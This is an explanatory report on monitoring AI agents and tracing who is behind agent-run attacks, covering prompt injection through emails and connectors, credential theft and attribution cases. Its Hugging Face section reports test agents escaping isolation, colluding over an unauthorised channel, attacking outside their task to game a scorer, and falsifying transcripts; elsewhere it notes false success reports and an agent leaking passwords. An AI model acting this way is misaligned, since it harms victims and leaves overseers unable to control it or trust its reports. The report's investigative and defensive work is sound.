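Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each while they worked on a coding task. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They were working in a test environment and might have taken more care with their own files. The study did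 not compare how often people and the classifier block harmless commands.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested a classifier for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about what it was protecting, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the classifier's miss rate on real traffic.

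Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much the monitor helped. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review.

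Live false-positive rates are lower than the 10% allowed in the Oxford benchmark, but they measure different things. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of tool calls, while the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for weapons classifiers is a share of queries. Neither rate measures how many false alarms a provider would have if it looked for hijacked assistants or intrusions split into parts.

Miss rates are even harder to measure in live use, because nobody knows how many harmful sessions a monitor failed to flag. OpenAI said its latest monitor for its own coding agents scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. But the company also acknowledged that it could not confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitoring system missed in varied real work, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. A provider can plant artificial attacks and count how many its monitor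 misses, as Apollo did, but this tests only the attacks that somebody thought to include.

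## Why is it hard to say who was responsible when the agent seems to be doing its job?

A monitor may catch an assistant sending a contract outside the company, but the alarm does not show who wanted the contract. To find out, investigators have to establish separately which agent and model acted, which account ran the agent, which instruction caused the action, and which person or group was responsible for that instruction.

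| Question | Where the answer may be | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent and model acted? | The deploying organisation's logs, or the agent's behaviour | Thousands of customers may use the same model |
| Which account ran it? | The provider's session logs | Somebody may have stolen the account or resold access to it |
| Which instruction caused the action? | The user's request, the content the agent read, its tools' descriptions and its saved memory | The author may be anonymous or may have used a false name |
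| Who stood behind the instruction? | Payments, sign-ins, seized equipment, other companies' records | The person may have worked for a client or a government |

Investigators can get stuck at any of these points. For example, Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to one French advertising agency, which took different political sides for different audiences. Anthropic knew the model, the account, the instructions and the agency that wrote them, but could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles.

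Investigators can also find a suspect before they identify the victims. Koi's researchers linked the postmark-mcp theft to a developer almost immediately, but neither Koi nor Postmark named anyone whose mail the developer had received.

Even complete answers would not settle who is to blame. Hardy asked who was at fault when the compiler overwrote the billing records, and concluded that the problem lay in how the compiler received its authority. If a hostile email caused the assistant to forward the contract, the person who wrote the email is responsible for the theft, but an administrator who let the assistant email strangers without approval may share the blame.

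### Five explanations for one line in a mail log

In the forwarded contract example, the mail log shows the employee's account, a valid token and an address outside the firm. At least five explanations fit that entry. For each one, the table lists the record that would best support it and the closest information in Microsoft's audit record for Copilot.

| Explanation | Record that would support it | Nearest information in Copilot's audit record |
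|---|---|---|
| The user asked for it | The text of a request to send the contract, made from the employee's usual device | The ID of the user's prompt |
| An email injected it | The text of a message the assistant had read, with the instruction and the outside address | The messages read, with a flag if Microsoft detected an injection |
| Somebody altered a connector | The connector's code and description, compared with a trusted copy | The plugin's name, ID and version |
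| A thief used the account | A sign-in from an unfamiliar device or place | The user's region at the time |
| The agent misjudged its task | The full session, with no sign of the other four and a visible mistake | The agent's ID and version, and the model's name |

The employee says nobody asked the assistant to send anything. But people forget requests, and a dishonest employee has good reason to blame the assistant. The text of the session would show whether anyone made a request, but the request may be too vague to settle the matter. If the employee had asked the assistant to "deal with anything urgent" and a client's email asked for the contract, people might honestly disagree about whether the employee had authorised the message.

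A hidden instruction in one of the week's emails would be strong evidence of an injection, but an assistant can read such an instruction and ignore it. Agents in the Oxford benchmark read and ignored the instruction in a third of the injection transcripts. The investigator would have a much stronger case if the outside address appeared in the hostile email and nowhere else in the session.

The instruction may also have arrived long before the theft. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agents that save information and reuse it in later tasks, notes that a harmful influence can stay inactive across several sessions. If the assistant had saved a false detail from an email in March and acted on it in June, the June transcript would not contain the hostile email. The investigator would need a record of when the assistant saved each item in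 its memory and where the item came from.

An altered connector leaves different traces depending on what the attacker changed. If new code adds a recipient, as in postmark-mcp, the outside address appears only in the mail server's log. If the attacker changed the connector's description to steer the model, the tool call will contain the outside address, just as it would after a hostile email. To tell an altered description from a hostile email, the investigator needs the description that the model read at the time, because a version number may show that something changed but not what.

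Records of changes can also be missing. Datadog Security Labs found that Microsoft's logs left out some administrative changes to agents built in Copilot Studio, although Microsoft's documentation said they were logged. An investigator who relied on the documentation could have concluded from the lack of an entry that nobody had changed the agent.

A thief with the employee's password could open the mailbox directly, and the mail log would then contain a message with no matching tool call. But if the thief opened the employee's assistant and asked for the contract, the transcript would show an ordinary request, and only the sign-in records could show that somebody else had typed it. The region in Copilot's audit record helps if the thief was in another country, but not if the thief was a colleague in the same office.

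An error by the agent is the hardest explanation to prove, because investigators mostly reach it by ruling out the others. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes such an error, made without any attacker. A coding assistant could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It then read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords, and leaked working passwords. Someone who saw only the files and the leak might reasonably have taken this for theft.

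Reasoning by elimination is unreliable when records are incomplete. If a company kept no copy of the emails its assistant read, an investigator would find no injection, unusual sign-in or changed connector, and might wrongly blame the model.

Some cases are also hard to classify as an error or an attack. A real client might email to ask for the signed contract, and the assistant might send it without checking with the employee. If an impostor had sent the same words, the assistant's behaviour and every log entry inside the firm could be identical. Only the sender and their motive would differ, and the firm's own records might not show either.

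Microsoft says the purpose of this kind of investigation is to find out what happened, what data was involved and whether anyone authorised the activity. Investigators can largely answer the first two questions from the audit records. To answer the third, they will usually also need the prompts and responses, and TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook directs them to separate systems for these.

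### Why the log names the employee

Many assistants connect to a mailbox through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to their account without sharing their password. The application receives a token instead, and what the mail service logs depends on what that token contains.

Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization* explains that an extension to the standard, RFC 8693, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. With delegation, the token identifies both the user and the agent acting for the user, so the mail service can record both. With impersonation, the agent appears to be the user, and the service may have no way to detect that an agent was involved.

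A company can approve an agent that acts on behalf of a user but install one that acts as the user. tianpan.co's *The OAuth Scope Your Agent Inherited When On-Behalf-Of Quietly Became Act-As* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, describes a security team that reads "agent acts on behalf of the user" in a specification and assumes that other systems can tell the agent from the user. The developers then use a token that makes the agent look like the user. When the agent later follows an instruction hidden in an email, the log lists the employee as the author of the action, and the investigation begins as a personnel review.

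The post describes a pattern its author has seen in several products rather than a documented case, so it doesn't show how often companies accuse the wrong person. But the mechanism is well established. *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends giving agents and people separate identities so that audit logs show unambiguously who or what took each action.

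Once employees know that the assistant sends mail under their names, anyone who leaks a document through it can also claim that a malicious email must have hijacked the assistant. Even with the employee's name in the log, the company can't disprove this without the text of the request and of the messages the assistant read.

An investigator could learn from a delegation token that an assistant sent the contract on this employee's behalf. The token identifies the agent and the account, but not the instruction the assistant followed. It would be the same whether the assistant obeyed its user or a stranger's email.

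### The agent's own explanation

An assistant's explanation of why it sent a message is weak evidence, because a language model keeps no separate record of its reasons. It writes a plausible explanation from the text in its input, and in a new session that text may be only what the investigator has supplied. If the hostile email is still in the input, it can influence the explanation as well as the original action.

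The coding assistant in Udinmwen's report admitted to the leak, but the admission mainly helps investigators decide where to look. Logs of the files it read and the text it produced would be much better evidence. Claims of success call for the same caution, since during the GTG-1002 intrusions Claude sometimes reported successes it had not had.

The reasoning an agent writes before it acts is more informative, because it at least dates from the time of the decision. Investigators still need to check it against records the agent could not change. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from one large incident, although each falsification was small. METR also had so much text to read that it delegated much of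 the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as "often-unreliable".

In METR's report, however, written reasoning let the researchers see that agents had joined an attack they recognised was outside their assigned tasks. Hugging Face, the victim, could not have learned this from its own logs.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, an attack without an attacker

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure over a weekend. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. By then, the company had removed the intruder and informed the police.

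Hugging Face collected more than 17,000 recorded events as evidence of what the agents did, and used AI to reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of days. It first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because an analyst's log of an attack contains much the same text as the attack. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

None of this identified the operator. Hugging Face thought the agents' software had probably come from a security research tool, but did not know which model the agents were using. It suggested that the model was either a hosted one that someone had jailbroken or an open-weight one without restrictions.

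The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had put the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said in a statement on 21 July that they had escaped and attacked the company in pursuit of "a rather narrow testing goal".

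OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence for several days before realising they were investigating the same incident. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Its test agents break into Hugging Face | Detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 | | Publishes its disclosure, with the operator unknown |
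| 17 | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 | Investigates an alert about unusual activity in its research systems and sees no link to Hugging Face | |
| 20 | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored with another company, and contacts Hugging Face | Confirms that it has already replaced two of those credentials, and recognises the storage account |
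| 21 | Announces that its models were responsible | |

On 17 July, OpenAI was therefore asking Hugging Face about an attack that OpenAI's own agents had carried out. The alert two days later came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the break-in. The company discovered the connection only by investigating what looked like an internal problem.

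Two matching credentials suggested that the companies might be looking at the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Together, these clues made a coincidence very unlikely, though each would have been ambiguous on its own. The server name, for instance, could have meant that an unknown attacker had also broken into OpenAI.

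The agents reached Hugging Face's systems through an application belonging to an unrelated customer of the cloud company Modal, and they stored material in another person's account. An investigator who traced the network traffic only to the first account or address could have accused one of these people, who were themselves victims. Chocron and colleagues point out that nothing in the traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

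OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June, one of its security tools detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the same type of test and advised that it did not need to stop. In early July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. Staff closed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Having the logs was not enough because incident responders did not realise how significant the activity was.

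Conditions for attribution were unusually good in this case. Hugging Face published its findings quickly, OpenAI had detailed records of its own agents, and the companies already had a business relationship. Above all, OpenAI was not trying to hide, whereas a criminal who found a victim's credentials in an agent's files would not contact the victim about them. Even so, it took four days from Hugging Face's announcement to connect the two investigations.

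### Who was responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion?

Even after OpenAI identified itself, the four questions had no simple answers. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. METR estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack, so no single agent was responsible. There was no customer account to ban, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

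The instruction is harder to identify. The test prompted the models to carry out advanced attacks on the software in the exercise. OpenAI wrote in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. A month later, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an automated scorer would mark their work. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, so its explanation rests on more detailed evidence than OpenAI's July statement. But that evidence covers only part of the communication between agents, and METR did not check OpenAI's report.

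People also disagree about whether "the agent did it" is a fair description. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who argues that this framing makes OpenAI look less responsible than it was. Cools points out that people decided to turn off the safeguards, and thinks the models followed their prompts.

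Cools is right that people chose the test, the safeguards and the isolation that failed. His claim that the models simply followed instructions is less convincing, since METR found agents that recognised the attack was outside their tasks and joined it anyway. OpenAI can be responsible for the decisions that made the attack possible even though nobody there directed it. A company that gives an AI office assistant more access than it needs can likewise be responsible for that decision, although it may also be the victim.

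The case is most troubling for an outside investigator because it looked so much like an ordinary attack. Hugging Face saw stolen credentials, a hidden operator and copied data, and reasonably called the operator an attacker. It could not have learned from its logs that no person wanted the data. An investigator who assumes that a person is behind every intrusion may look for a motive that does not exist. A real attacker may also now claim that an agent acted alone.

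### Stolen keys and innocent owners

In the Hugging Face case, the provider's records led to the right organisation, but when an attacker uses a stolen key to an AI service, the records point to the key's owner. Anthropic explains that this gives the thief cover, and that the thief can also sell the key or use computing power at the owner's expense.

Three groups in Anthropic's September 2026 report used stolen keys in different ways.

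| Group | How it got the keys | What it did with them |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014, linked to ShinyHunters | From the systems of companies that supplied software to its targets | Used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminals | By injecting instructions into an AI supplier's automated testing system | Switched to the supplier's keys and continued attacking the supplier and others |
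| GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist | By searching public software for exposed keys | Ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, with its requests mixed into the owners' traffic |

In the GTG-50014 case, the owner of the stolen key may not have made any mistake when it was taken, because the attackers stole keys from software suppliers. They then used one to break into a French retail chain and probe an online identity service. If the retailer had asked Anthropic who was behind the attack, the account records alone would have identified the key's owner, who was also a victim.

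GTG-50020's keys could have been even more misleading, because the group used the supplier's own keys while it continued to attack the supplier. In the provider's records, this could look like a company testing its own security, which providers want to permit. But the group also tried to break into about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, which would be much harder to explain as a test.

The activist in the GTG-50029 case spread the work over several keys while the owners' normal requests continued, which made a sudden change in an account harder to notice. An owner may notice a higher bill, but a large company with many developers may overlook a modest increase.

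Thieves also sell stolen keys to brokers, who supply resellers of cheap AI access. An account's log can then contain requests from its owner, a thief and unrelated customers of a reseller. The investigator has to use the times, network addresses and subjects of the requests to separate them by sender before attributing any of them.

Anthropic discovered all three operations, so attackers who use stolen keys can still be detected. The content of their requests can reveal targets, tools or aliases that belong to someone other than the account owner. But the company's report covers only the cases it found, and doesn't show how many other owners have had attackers on their accounts. The keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's, so the owners were often better placed than Anthropic to discover the theft.

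Investigators also used to treat a large, technically difficult campaign as a sign of a government or an experienced team. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable signal of who is behind an operation. The activist was one person, but tracked 42 targets and got into the internal systems of at least 14. An investigator who judged by scale might have looked for an organisation.

### Do human attackers pose the same problem?

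Attackers hid behind stolen accounts and other people's computers long before they had agents. Chocron and colleagues, who want providers to adopt a new tracing method, accept that human attackers are also hard to identify and that agents are not inherently more anonymous. They write that existing methods are sufficient for individual incidents, where investigators combine records from several companies, follow payments and use legal powers until they reach the operator. They describe the problem as "throughput, not feasibility", meaning that the difficulty lies in doing this for many incidents.

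The Hugging Face case supports this. The two companies made the connection by comparing credentials, a server name and a storage account, as investigators could have done with a human attacker. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from a security training organisation, finds the operator's speed and autonomy new, but not its moves. It recommends familiar measures such as short-lived credentials and closer monitoring of the accounts that software uses.

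Chocron and colleagues argue that this kind of investigation cannot keep up with agents, because one person can run many agents, a single task can create many sessions, and companies must negotiate separately over each incident. They compare this problem to that of the public catalogue of software flaws. Submissions to the catalogue rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the backlog at NIST, the American standards agency, kept growing even after the agency began processing 45% more entries.

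The comparison shows that careful manual work can fall behind, but describing a software flaw is very different from identifying a criminal. Chocron and colleagues also cite a forecast that 40% of business applications will contain agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Crime won't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of agents, and one investigation may explain hundreds of incidents if the same operator is behind them, as with the agents at OpenAI.

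Agents make it harder to find out which message caused an action. When an employee sends a contract to a fraudster, the investigator can ask what the employee believed and which message was convincing. The employee may lie or forget, but usually remembers something. An assistant that sends the contract may have obeyed a sentence in one of dozens of emails, and if nobody kept the text, the investigator may have no evidence of that instruction.

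Delay can also make a case impossible to investigate, because companies delete logs. Microsoft keeps its audit records of employees' use of other companies' AI applications for 180 days. Suppose one investigator receives a new case every week, needs two weeks for each, and handles them in order. Each case waits a week longer than the one before, so after about a year the investigator would be opening cases whose logs had just been deleted. An early request to preserve the logs would prevent this, but only if the victim already knew which company held them.

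## How have investigators identified the people behind agent-run attacks?

Investigators can attribute an attack to a country, to a group that other researchers already track, or to a named person. They may be confident about one of these while knowing little about the others. Anthropic attributed GTG-1002's intrusions to a Chinese state-sponsored group without naming anyone in it. In the GTG-10007 case, Anthropic identified two students but did not establish whether they worked for a government.

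The table compares the evidence in four of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic rarely says where a clue came from, so the placement of clues in the two middle columns is partly inferred. For example, either prompts or a messaging channel could show an investigator that a user speaks Russian.

| Case and attribution | Clues probably from Claude's records | Clues from more traditional sources | What Anthropic has not published |
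|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002: a Chinese state-sponsored group, with high confidence | Office hours, free weekends and a pause on a Chinese holiday | Infrastructure and behaviour like those of earlier Chinese groups; targets | The infrastructure, the names of the earlier groups and some other evidence |
| GTG-20006: consistent with reports of a link to Midnight Blizzard | Planned targets; automated workflows | Russian language, a handle, methods and targets | The operator's real name |
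| GTG-10007: Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, including two undergraduates | Saved target lists and instructions | Language, location, studies and work history | The students' names and how Anthropic identified them |
| GTG-50014: suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Attack workflows; an operator's claims about bug bounties | French language, aliases, a domain name and exposed servers | Real names and most of the evidence for the link to ShinyHunters |

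### GTG-1002 and the office hours

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible for the campaign, Fortune (2025) reported. But Anthropic's full report gives no evidence for this, and The Record noted that the company had not explained the link to Beijing.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave reasons for linking the hackers to the Chinese state in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets closely matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. The usage logs provided weaker clues. The operators mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off, and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

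Office hours can point to a time zone, but China shares its time zone with Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia. The holiday narrows the search, though people at a private Chinese company would also have had the day off. The infrastructure could be much stronger evidence if the group used servers that only an earlier Chinese group controlled. Outsiders can't judge this because Klein did not identify the servers or the groups. He also said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

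Klein said Anthropic had shared technical indicators privately with technology firms and research labs, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of the case.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought parts of the operation did not fit a group interested only in espionage. She argued that Chinese state hackers could use private models and would expect an American company to notice them, so this group must have wanted attention. That is possible, but the group may have wanted the most capable model it could get. It also gave its agents small, innocent-looking tasks, which would be odd if it wanted Anthropic to catch it.

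MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes the group more cautiously as a "likely China nexus espionage actor". This wording allows for a link to China without establishing that the Chinese government directed the group. MITRE's entry relies on Anthropic's account, so it is not an independent assessment.

China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had made accusations without evidence and that the Chinese government opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. A government would probably deny involvement whether or not it was responsible, but the ministry was right that Anthropic's report contained no evidence for the attribution. Klein's reasons make it plausible that a Chinese group was responsible, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's high confidence is justified.

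### GTG-20006 and the match with Microsoft's findings

Anthropic words its attribution of GTG-20006 less strongly but has better outside support for it. The company traced part of the operation to a Russian speaker using the handle "JackPoterz", whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR.

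Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) covers the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic connects to GTG-20006. Microsoft attributes them to a group it calls Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. Its reasons include similar device code phishing, similar ways of taking email from Microsoft 365, contact with victims through messaging apps, and similar victims.

Anthropic could see the requests to Claude, while Microsoft could examine the malware and activity around its own sign-in service. Some of their findings match closely. For example, Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc", and Microsoft found a program that installed itself under the name "Cloud Sync Service".

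Microsoft also published four domains, six network addresses and two file hashes that other companies can look for in their own records. A match would help confirm that the attacks happened, but would not by itself show that Russian intelligence was behind them.

Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so the confirmation is not fully independent. An attacker's methods can also resemble those of more than one group. Microsoft noticed some similarities with an earlier operation by Forest Blizzard, a different Russian group, before attributing the campaign to Midnight Blizzard. The security company ReliaQuest described part of the campaign on 23 July and thought the aim was to get into corporate travellers' accounts, a goal less specific to espionage.

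To connect JackPoterz to the SVR, an investigator has to establish that this Claude user belonged to the group behind the hotel attacks, that the group was part of Midnight Blizzard, and that Midnight Blizzard works for the SVR. The American and British attribution covers only the last of these. This is still the best supported of the four cases, because a second company reached a compatible conclusion from its own evidence.

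### GTG-10007 and the two students

Anthropic believes that GTG-10007's operators probably lived in Changsha, in China's Hunan province, and identifies two as undergraduates in a university's school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive hacking.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this. The details could have come from the students' conversations with Claude, since people often ask assistants for help with coursework and job interviews, or from a professional networking site or account registration details. Leaving out the names protects two people who have not had a chance to answer the accusation, but it also makes the identification impossible to check.

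The students' identities do not show whether they were working for a client. Anthropic calls the activity espionage and says the group collected material "aligned with state intelligence priorities", such as military doctrine and reports on regional defence. It does not attribute the operation to the Chinese government.

The automated workflows scanned foreign governments' networks, but the operators' manual intrusions targeted only victims inside China. These targets could fit a government contractor, a criminal business or ambitious students building up their skills, so they do not settle the question either. The group also had more members than the two students Anthropic identified. CyberScoop overstates the students' role when it introduces the case as two undergraduates who ran an automated exploit operation.

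### GTG-50014 and the careless thief

Many of the published clues in the GTG-50014 case came from carelessness. One French-speaking operator, who used the aliases "frkoo", "MeowSHA" and "blazespider", exposed the address of a server used in the thefts, several Telegram bot access tokens, and a proxy with its login details written into the configuration. The operator also uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network.

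The same person registered a domain that imitated the French national police and ran a shop for stolen payment cards on it. Investigators have long used mistakes like these to identify hackers. A server's address can lead to the company that rented out the server and then to a payment, and an alias may appear on an old forum account with a real email address. Anthropic published network addresses and Telegram group identifiers for others to follow up, but it has not named the person.

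The evidence that these operators belonged to ShinyHunters is thinner. Anthropic calls them "suspected" affiliates and accepts that they seemed to use separate tools and workflows, but concludes from their similar approaches and aims that they were part of the same operation. These similarities alone would not be enough to identify a group, because many criminals steal credentials, copy customer data and demand money not to publish it. Anthropic may have better evidence that it has not released.

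The name ShinyHunters has also referred to different people over time. According to *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (Krebs, 2026), criminals living in France mainly ran the group when it began in 2019. As police arrested them one by one, control eventually passed to "Rey", a teenage hacker from Jordan. A French-speaking member would fit the group's history, but so would members from several other countries.

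Attackers can also plant a familiar name to mislead people. Krebs (2026), in *ShinyHunters Extorted Boeing Spin-off Prior to Arrests*, reports that Rey boasted online about two hacks after Dutch police arrested another suspect. Rey's posts included an avatar associated with that man's former alias, apparently to make him look responsible for both hacks. An investigator therefore needs to check whether the owner of an alias also controlled the servers or accounts used in the attack.

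### Has sophistication stopped being a clue?

Anthropic no longer treats an attack's sophistication as a clue to who is behind it, because models now do the research, programming and data processing that once required a skilled team. It thinks state and criminal attackers now differ mainly in intent.

Two of its cases show that an attacker's technical sophistication can be a misleading clue to their identity. The lone activist GTG-50029 used Claude to develop a previously undocumented way into WordPress websites, which worked on at least four sites. GTG-1002, the suspected state group, relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. An investigator who considered only the originality of their techniques might have thought the activist was more likely to be an intelligence agency.

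But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often relying on sophistication would mislead an investigator. In November 2025, Anthropic described GTG-1002 as "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated". Klein estimated the work would have taken about ten people without AI, and said the hardest part was building the framework, which people had to do themselves. By September 2026, attackers could download public frameworks such as PentAGI that did much of the same job, so a similar framework would now be weaker evidence of an organised team.

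Intent is also an imperfect clue to an attacker's identity, since investigators usually have to infer it from the choice of targets and what happens to the stolen data. GTG-20006's interest in Ukrainian officials and drone technology suggests espionage, and the ransom demands in GTG-50014 suggest crime. GTG-10007 is harder to classify because it took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a foreign government agency. Even when the intent is clear, it can distinguish espionage from crime but doesn't identify the attacker.

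In their study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues propose examining what attackers have a model do inside a victim's network and the scaffolding that lets the model link the stages of an attack. Some techniques, such as stealing credentials from a compromised machine and installing hidden control programs on web servers, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk users. When the researchers removed technical skill from the risk score, the six highest-scoring users stayed in the same order.

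These signs indicate how dangerous a user is but don't identify the user, since a criminal and a spy could both get a high score. Scaffolding may still help an investigator connect accounts if it contains distinctive instructions that the operator wrote and reused. Anthropic found propaganda operations that reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. A framework that anyone can download is much less useful for connecting accounts, because two strangers may both be running it.

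### What do an attacker's conversations add?

In a conventional investigation, investigators have to infer an attacker's purpose from evidence such as malware on a machine or connections to a server. An AI provider may also have the attacker's own description of that purpose. GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies, and a victim could reasonably have assumed that the group wanted money or customer data, but Anthropic knew from the group's stated goal that it was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model.

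The records may also show which decisions a person made. GTG-1002's operators reviewed Claude's findings before approving an attack or data theft. If investigators could show who typed an approval, they would have good evidence that the person knew what the agent was about to do. This could help rebut a suspect's claim that an agent acted alone.

An AI provider can read the prompts of an attacker it has not identified, sometimes while the attack is still being planned, and can search other accounts for the same targets or phrases. Police could already read attackers' private messages on seized laptops before AI assistants existed, but they normally have to find a suspect before they can seize a laptop.

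Attackers' conversations with an AI model can still mislead investigators. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies, so investigators could not rely on what they said about themselves. Attackers can also write in a second language, share an account or use somebody else's API key. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data in the GTG-1002 case. This made the large amount of data manageable, but people would have needed to check any conclusion that affected the attribution.

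More automation will probably leave investigators with fewer of the attacker's own words. Klein described an operator who entered a target and clicked a button, after which the framework and Claude produced most of the text. GTG-10007's thirteen collection agents ran on a schedule with nobody present, so their activity at 3am would not show when the operators slept. Working hours like those in the GTG-1002 case will therefore become less useful as evidence.

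Outsiders cannot assess this evidence unless the provider releases some of it. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing GTG-1002 but wanted more detail, including prompts, code samples and examples of where the model failed. She mainly wanted defenders to be able to learn from the material. Selected prompts could also let other researchers check Anthropic's claims about language or intent. Anthropic would have to remove victims' data and anything that would help someone repeat the attack.

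### Arrests and other legal action

Police have arrested suspected members of ShinyHunters, but no public link is known between them and the users Anthropic banned in the GTG-50014 case. Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old man from Amsterdam on 15 September 2026. Two weeks later, a court in Rotterdam ordered him held for another 90 days, according to ABC News' *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention* (2026). The FBI's director called him one of the group's alleged leaders.

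Jordanian authorities then detained Rey, who was reportedly helping the FBI identify other members. CBS News' *FBI arrests suspected member of ShinyHunters* (2026) reports another arrest in October over a hack of the FBI's jobs website. Krebs reported that by 19 October, investigators had also identified executives at two ransom negotiation firms who had unusually close relations with the group. Sources told Krebs that one of them had helped run the website used to pressure victims to pay.

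Anthropic's findings may have contributed little to the arrests, because the FBI moved unusually quickly after the group stole sensitive data from its jobs website. But Anthropic had told government authorities about the ShinyHunters affiliates, and this may have helped in ways that neither side has disclosed. The Dutch police seized data storage devices and were examining them, which could show whether the suspect used AI agents.

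For the other three cases, Anthropic reports banning accounts and sharing information, but does not report any arrest, indictment or sanction. Governments have difficulty arresting hackers who work for another state and stay inside its borders, but can still charge these hackers in their absence or impose sanctions. An indictment would not prove guilt, but it could make public some of the evidence that Anthropic has withheld.

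## What would make an agent's actions traceable?

In the cases so far, investigators relied on attackers' mistakes and on records that companies had kept for other reasons. Researchers, standards bodies and software companies are now designing records specifically to trace agents.

| Method | Question it helps answer | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Signals placed in what an agent reads | Which account ran the agent? | The provider and an authorised investigator |
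| Separate credentials and signed permissions | Which agent acted, and who authorised it? | The deploying organisation and the services its agent uses |
| Provenance records | Which text led to the action? | The deploying organisation |

### A signal the provider can search for

A target can see what an agent does but not whose account it runs on, and the provider has the opposite problem. Chocron and colleagues propose to connect the two with canaries. Unlike a decoy document, which raises an alarm when somebody opens it, a canary of this kind is a signal that should turn up in the provider's logs after the agent reads it. The protocol has four steps:

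1. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places signals in content that the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent read them, then sends the providers a list of the signals and a narrow time window.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. The provider ranks the matching sessions. It can then deal with the accounts itself or return the results to the body that asked.

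Investigators can place the signals most easily when the agent is already in contact with someone. In a romance fraud, for example, they could add signals to the victim's replies. An agent that scans companies' servers chooses its own targets, so investigators have to predict the next one and leave signals there. If they guess wrong, they learn nothing, but they don't put anyone else under suspicion.

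The simplest signal is an exact piece of text, such as an invented reference number in a customer service message. The provider only has to search for that text, and another customer's session is very unlikely to contain the same random number. In tests by Chocron and colleagues, the search found every such code that reached the model.

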